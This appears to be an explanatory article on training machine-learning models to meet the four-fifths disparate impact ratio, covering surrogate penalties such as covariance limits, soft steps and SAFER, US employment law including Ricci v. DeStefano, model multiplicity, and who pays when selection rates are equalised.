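The experiments used income data for 45,222 people and marketing data for 41,188 bank clients, and averaged results over five random splits into training and test data. Tightening the limit to zero raised the ratio on the training data to 1. On test data, models trained with the limit did about as well as an earlier penalty method that needs each person's group to make decisions. A method that resampled the training data never got the ratio to 0.8. In a test with several racial groups, selection rates became nearly equal with a modest loss of accuracy, except for a group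 that made up 0.8% of the data.

For the bank, the models raised the ratio only by rejecting favoured-group clients whom the original model would have selected. Zafar and colleagues therefore tried a version that minimises the covariance while forbidding such rejections. It selected more people from both groups and was less accurate at the same ratio.

They acknowledge that the link between the covariance and the ratio is only empirical. No formula gives the c that produces a ratio of 0.8, so a developer has to try several values and measure the ratio each time.

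### Equal averages, unequal rates

*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) points out that substitutes differ mainly in what they replace the yes-or-no decision with. Another common choice is the score itself, so a group's average score replaces its selection rate. In the invented example below, each group has ten people and the cut-off is 0.5.

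| Group | Scores | Average score | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Eight at 0.55, two at 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Second | Two at 0.90, eight at 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The ratio is 0.25, but the average scores are equal, so a penalty on their difference is zero whatever its weight. The covariance is also zero if d is the score minus 0.5.

The substitute can also make the opposite error and show a gap when selection rates are equal. If everyone in one group scores 0.95, everyone in the other scores 0.70, and both scores pass the cutoff, the employer selects them all and the ratio is 1. The substitute still measures a gap of 0.25, and training would give up accuracy to close it. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves that no single correction factor can fix both errors.

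A group's average score equals its expected selection rate if the employer selects each person at random with a probability equal to their score. Most employers use a cut-off instead.

### Models that meet the condition and stay unfair

In the main critique of these substitutes, *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) proved that adding the same amount to everyone's score leaves the covariance unchanged. For the bell curves in the first section, which are half a standard deviation apart, the covariance is the same at every cut-off, while the ratio ranges from 0.82 to 0.27.

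They also found that the covariance limit has little effect on flexible models. They trained models on 1,000 people from the income data, varying the fairness limit and how freely the model could fit the data. When the model was free to fit closely, tightening the limit did not change the gap in selection rates on new data. They attribute this to a flexible model being able to move a few people's scores a long way, which balances the averages but changes few decisions.

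*Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) uses two functions to bound the gap between selection rates, one from above and one from below, which keeps the problem convex. Lohaus and colleagues tried such a pair on a small artificial dataset, with the same limit in both directions, and found that no model could meet the conditions unless the limit was above 1.13. Two selection rates can never differ by more than 1, so every model already meets a limit that high.

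Their own method, SearchFair, minimises

loss + λ × (substitute for the signed gap) + a term that keeps the model simple.

With λ at zero the model favours one group, and with λ large enough it favours the other. Under mild conditions the actual gap changes continuously between these values, so some λ makes it zero. SearchFair halves the range ten times to find that λ, training a model and measuring its real decisions each time, so the substitute only has to move the gap in the right direction. This search, like the grid of multipliers that Agarwal and colleagues suggested, suits two groups much better than four.

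Lohaus and colleagues compared SearchFair with two covariance-type limits and with the method of Cotter and colleagues on six datasets, repeating each experiment ten times. Only SearchFair and Cotter's method reliably brought the gap on test data close to zero, and on the Dutch data and celebrity photographs they were slightly less accurate as a result. The covariance-type limits did reasonably well with linear models on the income and Dutch data, but usually did worse with flexible models.

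On the income data, the methods that equalized selection rates did so by predicting "low income" for almost everyone. The experiments measured only differences between selection rates, and when the rates are this low, a small difference does not establish that the ratio reached 0.8.

### Steeper steps

One response to this critique was to make the substitute resemble a decision more closely. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Replacing each decision with σ((score − 0.5)/h) gives a soft step at the cut-off, and a smaller width h makes the step steeper. The table applies this to the example with equal average scores.

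| Substitute | First group's rate | Second group's rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Soft step, h = 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Soft step, h = 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Soft step, h = 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Actual decisions | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

A steeper step approximates the yes-or-no decision more accurately but gives the model less to learn from. For a person who scores 0.40, the slope of the step is 2.1 when h is 0.05 and only 0.005 when h is 0.01. As h shrinks, the step approaches the decision itself, which has no gradient.

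Yao and colleagues argue that distance from the decision boundary works badly as a substitute because a few people very far from the boundary can dominate a group's average. In models they trained with a covariance limit, most people were close to the boundary, but about 8% in the income data and 5% in COMPAS were very far from it, nearly all on the selected side. A sigmoid limits each person's contribution to at most 1. On income, COMPAS and bank data, their steeper sigmoid left smaller differences in selection rates than the unbounded substitutes did, with similar accuracy and less variation between runs.

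They also tried multiplying one group's substitute by a correction factor, recalculated from the model's actual decisions after each round of training. This helped the unbounded substitutes but sometimes made the sigmoids slightly worse. Evening out the group sizes, by dropping people from the larger group or duplicating people in the smaller one, also reduced the gap, though accuracy sometimes fell.

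In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) impose the four-fifths rule during training as a constraint instead of a penalty, requiring each group's smoothed rate to be at least 0.8 times the other's. They replace the step function with a ramp from 0 to 1 with rounded corners, which they often found better than the sigmoid. They report that the trained models kept closely to the requested limits. Raising the weight of a penalty until it had the same effect could reduce accuracy much more.

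Yao and colleagues warn that a very steep step makes training harder, but Khatti and colleagues had no such trouble with an optimiser designed for constraints.

Both papers give guarantees for the difference in rates. If every smoothed decision is within γ of 0 or 1, each group's smoothed rate is within γ of its actual rate, so the difference can be wrong by at most 2γ. Khatti and colleagues state a limit of γ, which is not quite right. Suppose γ is 0.1 and everyone in one group has a smoothed decision of 0.9, while in the other group eight of every nine people have 1 and the ninth has 0.1. Both smoothed rates are 0.90, but the actual rates are 1 and 0.89, a difference of 0.11.

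A guarantee on the difference between selection rates protects their ratio poorly when selection is rare. Suppose two groups have actual rates of 2% and 1%, and each rejected person still counts as 0.05 after smoothing. The smoothed rates are then 6.9% and 6.0%, and their ratio is 0.86, which passes the four-fifths rule although the actual ratio is 0.5. When a model selects few people, the smoothed step needs to be steep enough that each rejected person counts for far less than the selection rate.

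### Logarithms and soft minimums

Once the rates are smooth, the division and the minimum remain. Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction:

−ln(ratio) = ln(higher rate) − ln(lower rate).

The penalty max(0, −ln(ratio) − 0.223) is zero whenever the ratio is at least 0.8, because −ln 0.8 is 0.223. For C against A in the invented table, it is 0.446 − 0.223 = 0.223. A given percentage change in a rate changes −ln(ratio) by the same amount whether the rate is high or low, which suits a ratio, but the gradient with respect to the rate is steep when the rate is low.

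For several groups, a developer can add up the penalties for all pairs or replace the lowest and highest rates with smooth versions:

soft minimum = (Σ pₖ^(−β))^(−1/β), soft maximum = (Σ pₖ^β)^(1/β).

The sums run over the groups, and a larger β brings the results closer to the true minimum and maximum. With β = 10, the invented table gives a soft minimum of 0.257 and a soft maximum of 0.506, so the soft all-pairs ratio is 0.51 instead of 0.52. The soft minimum depends on every group's rate. If all the rates change by the same percentage, 88% of the change in the soft minimum comes from D, 11% from C and 1% from B, so training can raise the rates of C and D together instead of alternating between them.

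The soft minimum is slightly too low and the soft maximum slightly too high, and the error grows with the number of groups. If 14 groups all have the same selection rate and β is 10, the soft ratio is 0.59, so training would penalize a gap that does not exist. Using averages instead of sums corrects the ratio for equal groups but raises the invented table's ratio to 0.67. With β = 50, the sums give 0.90 for the 14 equal groups, but C's share of the response in the invented table falls to almost zero. A developer can start with a low β and raise it during training.

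Applying the same formula to the ratios of adjacent pairs smooths the neighbour ratio. This makes the measure easier to train on but doesn't strengthen its weak guarantee.

Foulds and colleagues built a training penalty from differential fairness, which limits the logarithm of the ratio between any two groups' probabilities of each outcome. They add λ × max(0, ε − ε₁) to the loss, where ε₁ is the target. Setting ε₁ to 0.223 corresponds to a ratio of at least 0.8 for both selections and rejections. The penalty covers intersectional groups directly, but it depends only on the worst pair. It also uses predicted probabilities instead of decisions, so, like average scores, it can miss disparities in the decisions. In the ten-person example, ε is 0 when computed from the probabilities but ln 4, or 1.39, when computed from the actual decisions.

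### Generalized Disparate Impact

Most of these penalties need separate groups, so a developer must cut a trait like age into bands. Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, avoid this by measuring how the model's output y changes with the trait x. In its simplest form the measure is

|cov(x, y) / var(x)|,

which is the steepness of the best straight line through the data. Despite its name, the measure is not a ratio. For a trait with two values it equals the difference between the groups' average outputs, so for the decisions on A and C it is 0.18. Like any difference in rates, it shrinks when a model lowers every group's selection rate in proportion.

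The two employers with five age bands had the same all-pairs ratio, 0.64. If the bands are equal in size, a straight line fitted to the selection rates falls by 4.5 percentage points per band at the first employer and 5.4 at the second, so the measure is slightly worse for the second, where the rate drops suddenly. But if a model favours people in their forties over both younger and older people, the line can be flat and the measure zero.

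Giuliani and colleagues therefore let the user add curves, such as x² and x³. The measure is the sum of the absolute coefficients in the best fit, and the penalty is λ × max(0, measure − q) for a chosen limit q. An earlier measure for continuous traits, the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi coefficient, allows any curve. If everyone in a dataset has a different age, some curve fits perfectly, so the coefficient is high even in random data. A short list of curves avoids this and makes clear which patterns the developer has ruled out.

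The measure extends to intersectional groups if the list also includes products of traits. In Duong and Conrad's example of four people, only the old man and the young woman get the favourable outcome. With age and sex alone, the measure is 0. Adding their product raises it to 0.5 if each trait is coded as −1 and 1, but to 4 if each is coded as 0 and 1. The limit q therefore depends on how the developer codes the traits, and no value of q corresponds to the four-fifths rule in general.

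### Weighing a gap against its sampling error

The penalties described so far treat a gap in a group of ten people the same as a gap in a group of 10,000. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes SAFER, a method whose penalty takes group size into account.

1. Compute each group's smoothed selection rate, using a sigmoid with h = 0.05, and the rate of everyone outside the group.
2. Measure how much better two separate rates explain the data than one shared rate. This gives a likelihood-ratio statistic, Λ.
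3. Estimate the standard error of the gap as |gap| / √Λ.
4. Penalise only the part of the gap above 1.96 standard errors, with a smooth transition around that point.

The table applies steps 2 to 4 to the invented figures, with actual selection rates in place of smoothed ones.

| Group | Rate minus everyone else's | 1.96 standard errors | Penalised part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.150 | 0.088 | 0.062 |
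| B | −0.014 | 0.094 | 0 |
| C | −0.113 | 0.107 | 0.006 |
| D | −0.167 | 0.140 | 0.027 |

D has the largest gap, but the evidence for A's gap is stronger because A has four times as many applicants. The penalty is therefore largest for A, and training can reduce it by selecting fewer people from A.

The program treats the threshold in the third column as fixed while it computes each gradient, because the model could otherwise lower its penalty by changing its predictions in ways that increase the standard error. It also applies a small penalty, with a weight of 0.003, to all groups, because training would otherwise stall when gaps get close to the threshold.

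SAFER tests whether the ratio is 1, not whether it is 0.8. A ratio of 1 means equal selection rates, so the ratio and the difference share the same test statistic and training penalty. Only the report on the finished model changes, because it can state the gap as the logarithm of the ratio. Testing against 1 makes SAFER a poor fit for a developer who has to reach 0.8. It penalises a ratio of 0.95 in a large group if the gap is significant, but may ignore a ratio of 0.5 in a small group. A test against 0.8 would check whether the interval for the ratio lies entirely below 0.8. SAFER also compares each group with everyone else, not with the group that has the highest rate.

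The main experiments use a different fairness measure, which compares the share of actual positives that a model identifies in each group. They count only the part of each gap that lies outside its confidence interval. The table shows the lowest log-loss each method reached while at least halving this measure on test data. Log-loss is the average of −ln(the probability the model gave to what happened), so lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.693.

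| Data | SAFER | Penalty on average scores | Best of two penalties from Buyl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| US incomes | 0.383 | 0.411 | 0.427 |
| COMPAS | 0.625 | 0.634 | 0.637 |
| German credit | 0.535 | 0.536 | 0.541 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.462 |
| US public health cover | 0.520 | 0.522 | 0.524 |

SAFER did best on all five datasets, although the margin on German credit is within the noise. Halving the measure still raised the log-loss, which was about 0.33 on the income data for a model without any fairness penalty.

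Much of the advantage comes from the soft step. Replacing it with average scores raised the log-loss from 0.43 to 0.57 at the same very small gap on the income data. For selection rates, SAFER also had a lower log-loss than a penalty on average scores at the same level of fairness on the three datasets tested. None of these experiments set a target for the ratio, so they support using the soft step but don't show that it achieves a ratio of 0.8.

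### Results for small groups

The income data had 228 groups defined by race, sex, age and birthplace, alone and in combination. Each had about 20 people in the training sample, only about five of them with high incomes. In the German credit data, almost no gap between groups was statistically significant. A strong penalty without the significance threshold raised the log-loss on that data from 0.53 to 0.69, no better than predicting a 50% chance every time, while adding the threshold kept it at about 0.53.

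The experimenters ran a closer test on artificial data, where they knew the true gaps. They created one large group and 34 smaller ones, and made 24 of the smaller groups 15 percentage points worse off. In the smallest of these 24, which had only about six actual positives each, a penalty on average scores cut the average gap by 9.0 points on the training data but only 3.7 on new data, so much of the apparent improvement was noise. SAFER cut it by 9.8 points on the training data and 7.1 on new data. Both methods raised the log-loss from 0.36 to about 0.46.

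The evidence for the threshold itself is weaker. On the artificial data, models with the threshold had smaller remaining gaps in the larger disadvantaged groups than models without it, but the differences were not statistically significant. On COMPAS, removing the threshold made no difference, and on the income data it mattered only when the penalty was strong.

The threshold also makes the test miss real gaps. In another experiment, where the true gap was 15 points, the test detected it in 9% of groups with about five actual positives, 52% of groups with about 30 and 95% of groups with about 120. When the test does not detect a gap, SAFER applies almost no pressure to close it. The paper recommends treating a group with no detected gap as unresolved. It suggests publishing the group's raw gap and size, collecting more data or merging groups, and looking for other evidence, such as how the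 decision procedure works and which inputs it uses.

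## Does training a model to pass the four-fifths test make it fair or lawful?

Passing the four-fifths test does not by itself make a model fair or lawful. A lottery passes, with an expected ratio of 1, even though it ignores qualifications. In *Jones v. City of Boston*, a federal appeals court found statistical evidence of disparate impact at a ratio of about 0.99. Some ways of raising the ratio are themselves illegal. The best argument for training on the ratio is that it pushes developers to look for a model with a smaller gap between groups, which they can often find with little loss of accuracy.

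### One rule taken for a whole body of law

Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace how the rule changed when it was adopted in software. Under the Guidelines, a few federal agencies generally treated a low ratio as evidence of disparate impact, and only in employment. Feldman and colleagues gave computer scientists a definition in which a ratio of 0.8 or less is disparate impact, in any kind of decision.

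The four-fifths test leaves out most of what a court considers. If women claim that a fire department discriminates against them in staffing its Brooklyn stations, someone first has to decide whether to compare the staff with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. The answer depends on the facts and the statute. The questions of cause and business necessity arise only after that.

Watkins and Chen examined seven software packages for checking fairness and found that six suggested a threshold of 0.8. The hiring company pymetrics described 0.8 in its package's documentation as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Another package, Aequitas, also applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to false positive rates. A commercial product for mortgage lenders used the threshold too, although federal fair-lending regulations do not mention it.

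They worry that a firm will present an easily computed number as proof of compliance and skip the harder work of finding out why the gap exists. They also invoke Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. But they had no data on whether the toolkits had harmed anyone. They count more than 600,000 total downloads of the packages, but their table shows that over half were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, the one package that suggests no threshold.

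Watkins and Chen also concede that Feldman and colleagues adopted the 0.8 value only for convenience of notation. They object mainly to the name and the legal claim. Their corrected formula divides the lowest rate by the highest, which gives the all-pairs ratio. A developer who publishes that number as a "selection rate ratio", as Fairlearn does, and claims nothing about the law avoids most of the criticism. Even then, users may add the 0.8 threshold themselves. Watkins and Chen found one data scientist who couldn't find it in Fairlearn and borrowed it from IBM's package.

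### A test for looking back, used to look forward

A developer has to guess who will apply, whereas courts compute selection rates for people who have already applied. Raghavan and Kim point out that a model may pass with applicants in New York and fail in Atlanta, or fail in New York a few years later.

A developer who chooses the test data can raise the ratio without changing how the model treats real applicants. In the invented table, the ratio for C against A is 0.64. If the developer adds 14 strong applicants from C to the test data and the model selects them all, C's rate rises to 46 of 114 and the ratio to 0.81. For some tools, it is unclear whom to count. When software searches a website's profiles and recommends ten people to a recruiter, nobody has applied, so the developer can pick whichever pool gives the best ratio.

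Raghavan and Kim also describe how hiring-software companies test a finished model for gaps between groups, remove the inputs that contribute most to them, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. Industrial psychologists have long run similar checks, but they also weigh how well the hiring test predicts job performance and what the alternatives are. A program that automatically enforces a ratio of 0.8 leaves no step at which someone makes that judgment.

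The best reply, from the same article, is that every measure of accuracy depends on labels, the recorded outcomes that the model learns to predict, and these may be biased. If managers have undervalued women's work for years, a model that predicts their performance reviews perfectly will score well on accuracy for both sexes. The gap will still appear in the selection rates, which are calculated without the reviews.

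Raghavan and Kim want audits to report selection rates, the model's accuracy at the cut-off the employer will use, its accuracy for each group, and whether people with the same score do equally well whatever their group. Developers can check the last three before release because their training data include outcomes. After release nobody can check them fully, since an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have done. Raghavan and Kim also argue that passing an audit should not shield a firm from lawsuits, because if it did, firms would choose their data to pass.

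### Whether the score predicts performance

Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC under President Biden, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the question under civil rights law for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. The disparate impact ratio cannot show this, because its formula contains no information about performance.

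Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024), in *Facets of Disparate Impact*, propose a measure that includes it, the Objective Fairness Index. For each group they calculate

(people wrongly selected − people wrongly rejected) / group size,

which equals the group's selection rate minus the share of its members who deserved selection. The index is one group's figure minus the other's. They illustrate it with invented promotions, modelled on a case in which a city threw out an exam because of its racial results.

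| Decision | Smaller group | Larger group | Ratio | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote by the exam | 1 of 6 promoted, 1 qualified | 8 of 18 promoted, 7 qualified | 0.38 | −0.06 |
| Promote nobody | 0 of 6 promoted, 1 qualified | 0 of 18 promoted, 7 qualified | 1, by convention | 0.22 |

The ratio flags the exam and approves of promoting nobody. The index does the opposite, since cancelling the promotions hurts the larger group more.

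Briscoe and Gebremedhin suggest treating index values between −0.3 and 0.3 as acceptable, or a narrower range when the predictions should be good. With a limit of 0.3, the index would not flag the cancelled promotions either. Wrong selections and wrong rejections also cancel out in the index. Suppose that 50% of A and 32% of C in the invented table would do well, and the employer selects those percentages by drawing lots within each group. The index is 0, although drawing lots does not predict who will do well. The index therefore measures whether each group gets as many places as its labels justify, and any bias in those labels also biases the index.

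The index can still be useful alongside the ratio. A simple model predicted employment from 393,236 census records in Georgia. The ratio suggested that the model favoured Pacific Islanders in seven of eight comparisons with other groups, but the index suggested this in only two. Briscoe and Gebremedhin suggest that if the ratio is far from 1 while the index is near 0, the cause probably lies outside the algorithm.

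### The legal bind

The case behind their example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, held fire department promotion exams. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates (58%), 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%) passed, so the Black and Hispanic pass rates were 0.54 and 0.34 times the white rate. No Black candidate on either exam scored high enough for immediate promotion. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued the city for disparate treatment.

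The Supreme Court (2009) ruled five to four for the firefighters. It held that an employer that takes a race-based step to avoid disparate impact liability must have a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The low pass rates were not enough, because they are only the first step in proving liability. New Haven also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller gap. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, would have required only good cause to doubt the exams.

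In the 1980s the US Employment Service ranked people who took its aptitude test against others of their own race. Congress banned this practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which prohibits adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The cut-offs of 0.554 for A and 0.365 for C in the earlier example would break this ban if the groups were racial and the score counted as a test result. A model's score for a résumé probably counts, but that is less certain than for a written exam.

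But an employer can also be liable for leaving a gap alone. Under Title VII, a worker can win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. Raghavan and Kim note that very few cases succeed this way, but the threat matters for software, where alternatives are easy to produce. In 2023 the EEOC warned in *Select Issues*, guidance it has since removed, that an employer might be liable for not adopting a fairer algorithm it had considered during development. The Guidelines, which the EEOC has now voted to withdraw, also told employers to look for alternatives when validating a test.

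The Supreme Court wrote that if New Haven certified the results of its firefighter exams and then faced a disparate impact suit, the city could cite the Court's ruling in its defense. In 2011 a federal appeals court nevertheless let a Black firefighter pursue such a suit over how the city had weighted the written and oral parts of those exams.

The federal government has since given employers more reason to leave gaps alone. In June, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026) issued an opinion that would make an employer liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible link to the job, according to the law firm Manatt's summary, *DOJ: EEOC's Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional*. Later that month, the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Employers can no longer defend a programme that favours a group by showing that they relied on those guidelines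 in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). Courts may reject the government's reading, and private plaintiffs can still sue over a gap or over efforts to close it.

### Group data in training and in decisions

The legal risk depends on when the developer uses group data.

| Use of group data | Example | Legal position in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing finished models | Train 100 models without group data and keep the one with the smallest gap | Probably the safest |
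| During training | Require a ratio of at least 0.8 | Disputed |
| At the decision | Apply a separate cut-off to each racial group | Banned for employment-related tests |
| After people have their results | Discard the results because of race | Needs a strong basis in evidence |

Those who think it is lawful to use group data in training can point to a passage in *Ricci*, where the Court wrote that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Training takes place before any applicant has a score, so every applicant faces the same model and nobody loses a result already earned. Kim argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that developers can take race into account when building a model without necessarily discriminating.

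The opposing argument is that training itself uses race. The method of Agarwal and colleagues lowers the penalty for selecting someone from D during training and raises it for selecting someone from A. An applicant from A who would have got the job without the constraint can argue that they were rejected because of race, even though the finished model does not take race as an input. The Justice Department's objection that the Guidelines push employers into race-based decisions would apply here too.

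A model that is not given applicants' group may also infer it from other inputs. In the earlier example, an applicant from A with an estimated 70% chance of belonging to C faces a cut-off of 0.42. An applicant from C with an estimated 10% chance faces a cut-off of 0.535, higher than the 0.50 that applied to everyone before the adjustment. The adjustment therefore benefits people who resemble the typical member of C and leaves some members of C worse off.

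The case for using group data in training seems strongest when it leads the developer to drop an irrelevant input, such as the distance to an applicant's home, and weakest when the constraint only changes which applicants near the cut-off are selected. Raghavan and Kim wrote in 2024 that employers' worries about liability had limited the use of group data in making decisions, and that methods that use it only in training had not yet been widely adopted either.

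### Models of similar accuracy with different gaps

If two models are equally accurate and one has a smaller gap between groups, an employer has little reason to use the other. Researchers call the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, measured how much the gap varies within such sets. They used standard datasets of German credit applications (1,000 people), American incomes (46,443) and health insurance records (184,308). They first estimated each person's probability of a positive outcome. Any other model reverses some of the most accurate model's decisions, and each reversal adds |2p − 1| expected mistakes, where p is that person's probability.

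The fairest model within a given accuracy limit narrows the gap in selection rates by reversing decisions where doing so reduces accuracy least. It rejects people with scores just above 0.5 in the group with the higher selection rate and selects people with scores just below 0.5 in the other group. Dai and colleagues compared this model with models drawn at random from those within the limit and with ordinary linear models trained under varied settings.

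On the German and health data, the fairest model eliminated the gap and reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On the income data, eliminating the gap reduced accuracy by slightly more than two points. Random models were usually much less fair. On the German data, if a two-point loss of accuracy were allowed, choosing the fairest of 40 random models would typically cut the gap by 46%. On the health data, drawing models at random barely helped, though varying the linear models worked better.

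These figures show what is possible in principle, because the set includes every conceivable pattern of decisions, many of which ordinary training could not produce. Rejecting people who score just above 0.5 in one group and selecting people who score just below it in the other also amounts to using a separate cut-off for each group. The method that eliminates the gap with almost no loss of accuracy is therefore one that the 1991 Act bans for employment tests. The random search is closer to what an employer could lawfully do, and its results were mixed.

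Switching to a model with nearly the same accuracy can reverse many decisions. Among models within two points of the most accurate one, the average model disagreed with it about 12% of the German applicants, 7% of the people in the income data and 5% of those in the health data. When Dai and colleagues closed the gap between women's and men's approval rates on the German data, accuracy fell by 0.4 points and the decision changed for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. Women were the smaller group, so each reversal among them changed their approval rate more than a reversal among men changed men's. Most of these women presumably gained, because the aim was to raise their rate, but women's outcomes depended more than men's on which model the lender chose.

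Similarly, *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) retrained many kinds of models on different samples of the same data and often found that the gap varied much more than accuracy did. It also offers a way to estimate how much additional retraining could narrow the gap, which would help a firm justify stopping. However, each model was trained on only a small sample, so the variation is probably larger than a firm with plenty of data would see.

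*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) tested a search that trains 100 models and keeps the one with the smallest gap on evaluation data. On the income data, the search significantly reduced the gap on new data for every type of model. On the German data, there was little room for improvement because the first model's gap was already small. The search also made it more likely that the firm would reject the model that turned out fairest on new data, because the chosen model's small gap on the evaluation data was partly due to luck. The paper concludes that courts should not punish firms merely for considering and rejecting a model that later proves fairer. This is a good argument against a strict reading of the EEOC's 2023 warning.

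*Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) questions whether equally accurate models will deliver all that researchers hope. If an employer has more qualified applicants than jobs, many different selections would be equally good, but the available models may all rank the same people at the top. If every model trained on a dataset learns to underrate some qualified people, retraining cannot fix the problem, and new inputs or better measures of performance may be needed.

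### Who pays for a higher ratio

The table shows three ways to bring the invented employer's all-pairs ratio from 0.52 to 0.80.

| Method | A | B | C | D | Total selected | People who lose a job | People who gain one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 100 | 60 | 32 | 13 | 205 | – | – |
| Add jobs | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 220 | 0 | 15 |
| Keep the number of jobs | 90 | 60 | 37 | 18 | 205 | 10 | 10 |
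| Cut jobs | 65 | 48 | 32 | 13 | 158 | 47 | 0 |

The last row is an example of levelling down. The philosopher Derek Parfit used such cases against the view that equality is good in itself. On that view, the last row is better than the original decisions in one respect, although 47 people are worse off and nobody is better off. Most people find this hard to accept. The Supreme Court allowed levelling down in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), when it let Jackson, Mississippi, close its public swimming pools to Black and white residents alike after a lower court had declared the city's enforced segregation unconstitutional.

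When the number of jobs is fixed, the higher rates for C and D come from a lower rate for A. Ten people from A lose out, probably those closest to the cut-off, and ten from C and D benefit. Whether that is fair depends on why the rates differed, which the ratio of 0.80 doesn't measure. If the old model favoured A because it gave credit for knowing a current employee, the ten people from A lose an advantage that had nothing to do with the work. If the old model predicted performance equally well for every group, they lose jobs that they were slightly more likely to do well than the people who replace them.

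Selecting fewer people with no gain for anyone is harder to defend, but it can sometimes be right. Some favourable decisions are mistakes that hurt the recipient, such as a loan the borrower cannot repay. If a lender has been making too many such loans to one group, lowering that group's approval rate protects its members. An employer may also have to stop using a faulty test before it has a better one. Ginsburg's dissent in *Ricci* rested partly on this idea. She accepted that the white firefighters deserved sympathy, but wrote that they had no vested right to promotion and thought the city had good reason to doubt its exams.

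Neither defence fits a model that selects fewer people only because that is the easiest way to satisfy a constraint, as the bank models of Zafar and colleagues did. Such a model is also open to legal challenge, because the rejected clients can show that only their group changed the outcome. A developer can find such cases by running the old and new models on the same applicants and counting how many people in each group gain a favourable decision and how many lose one.
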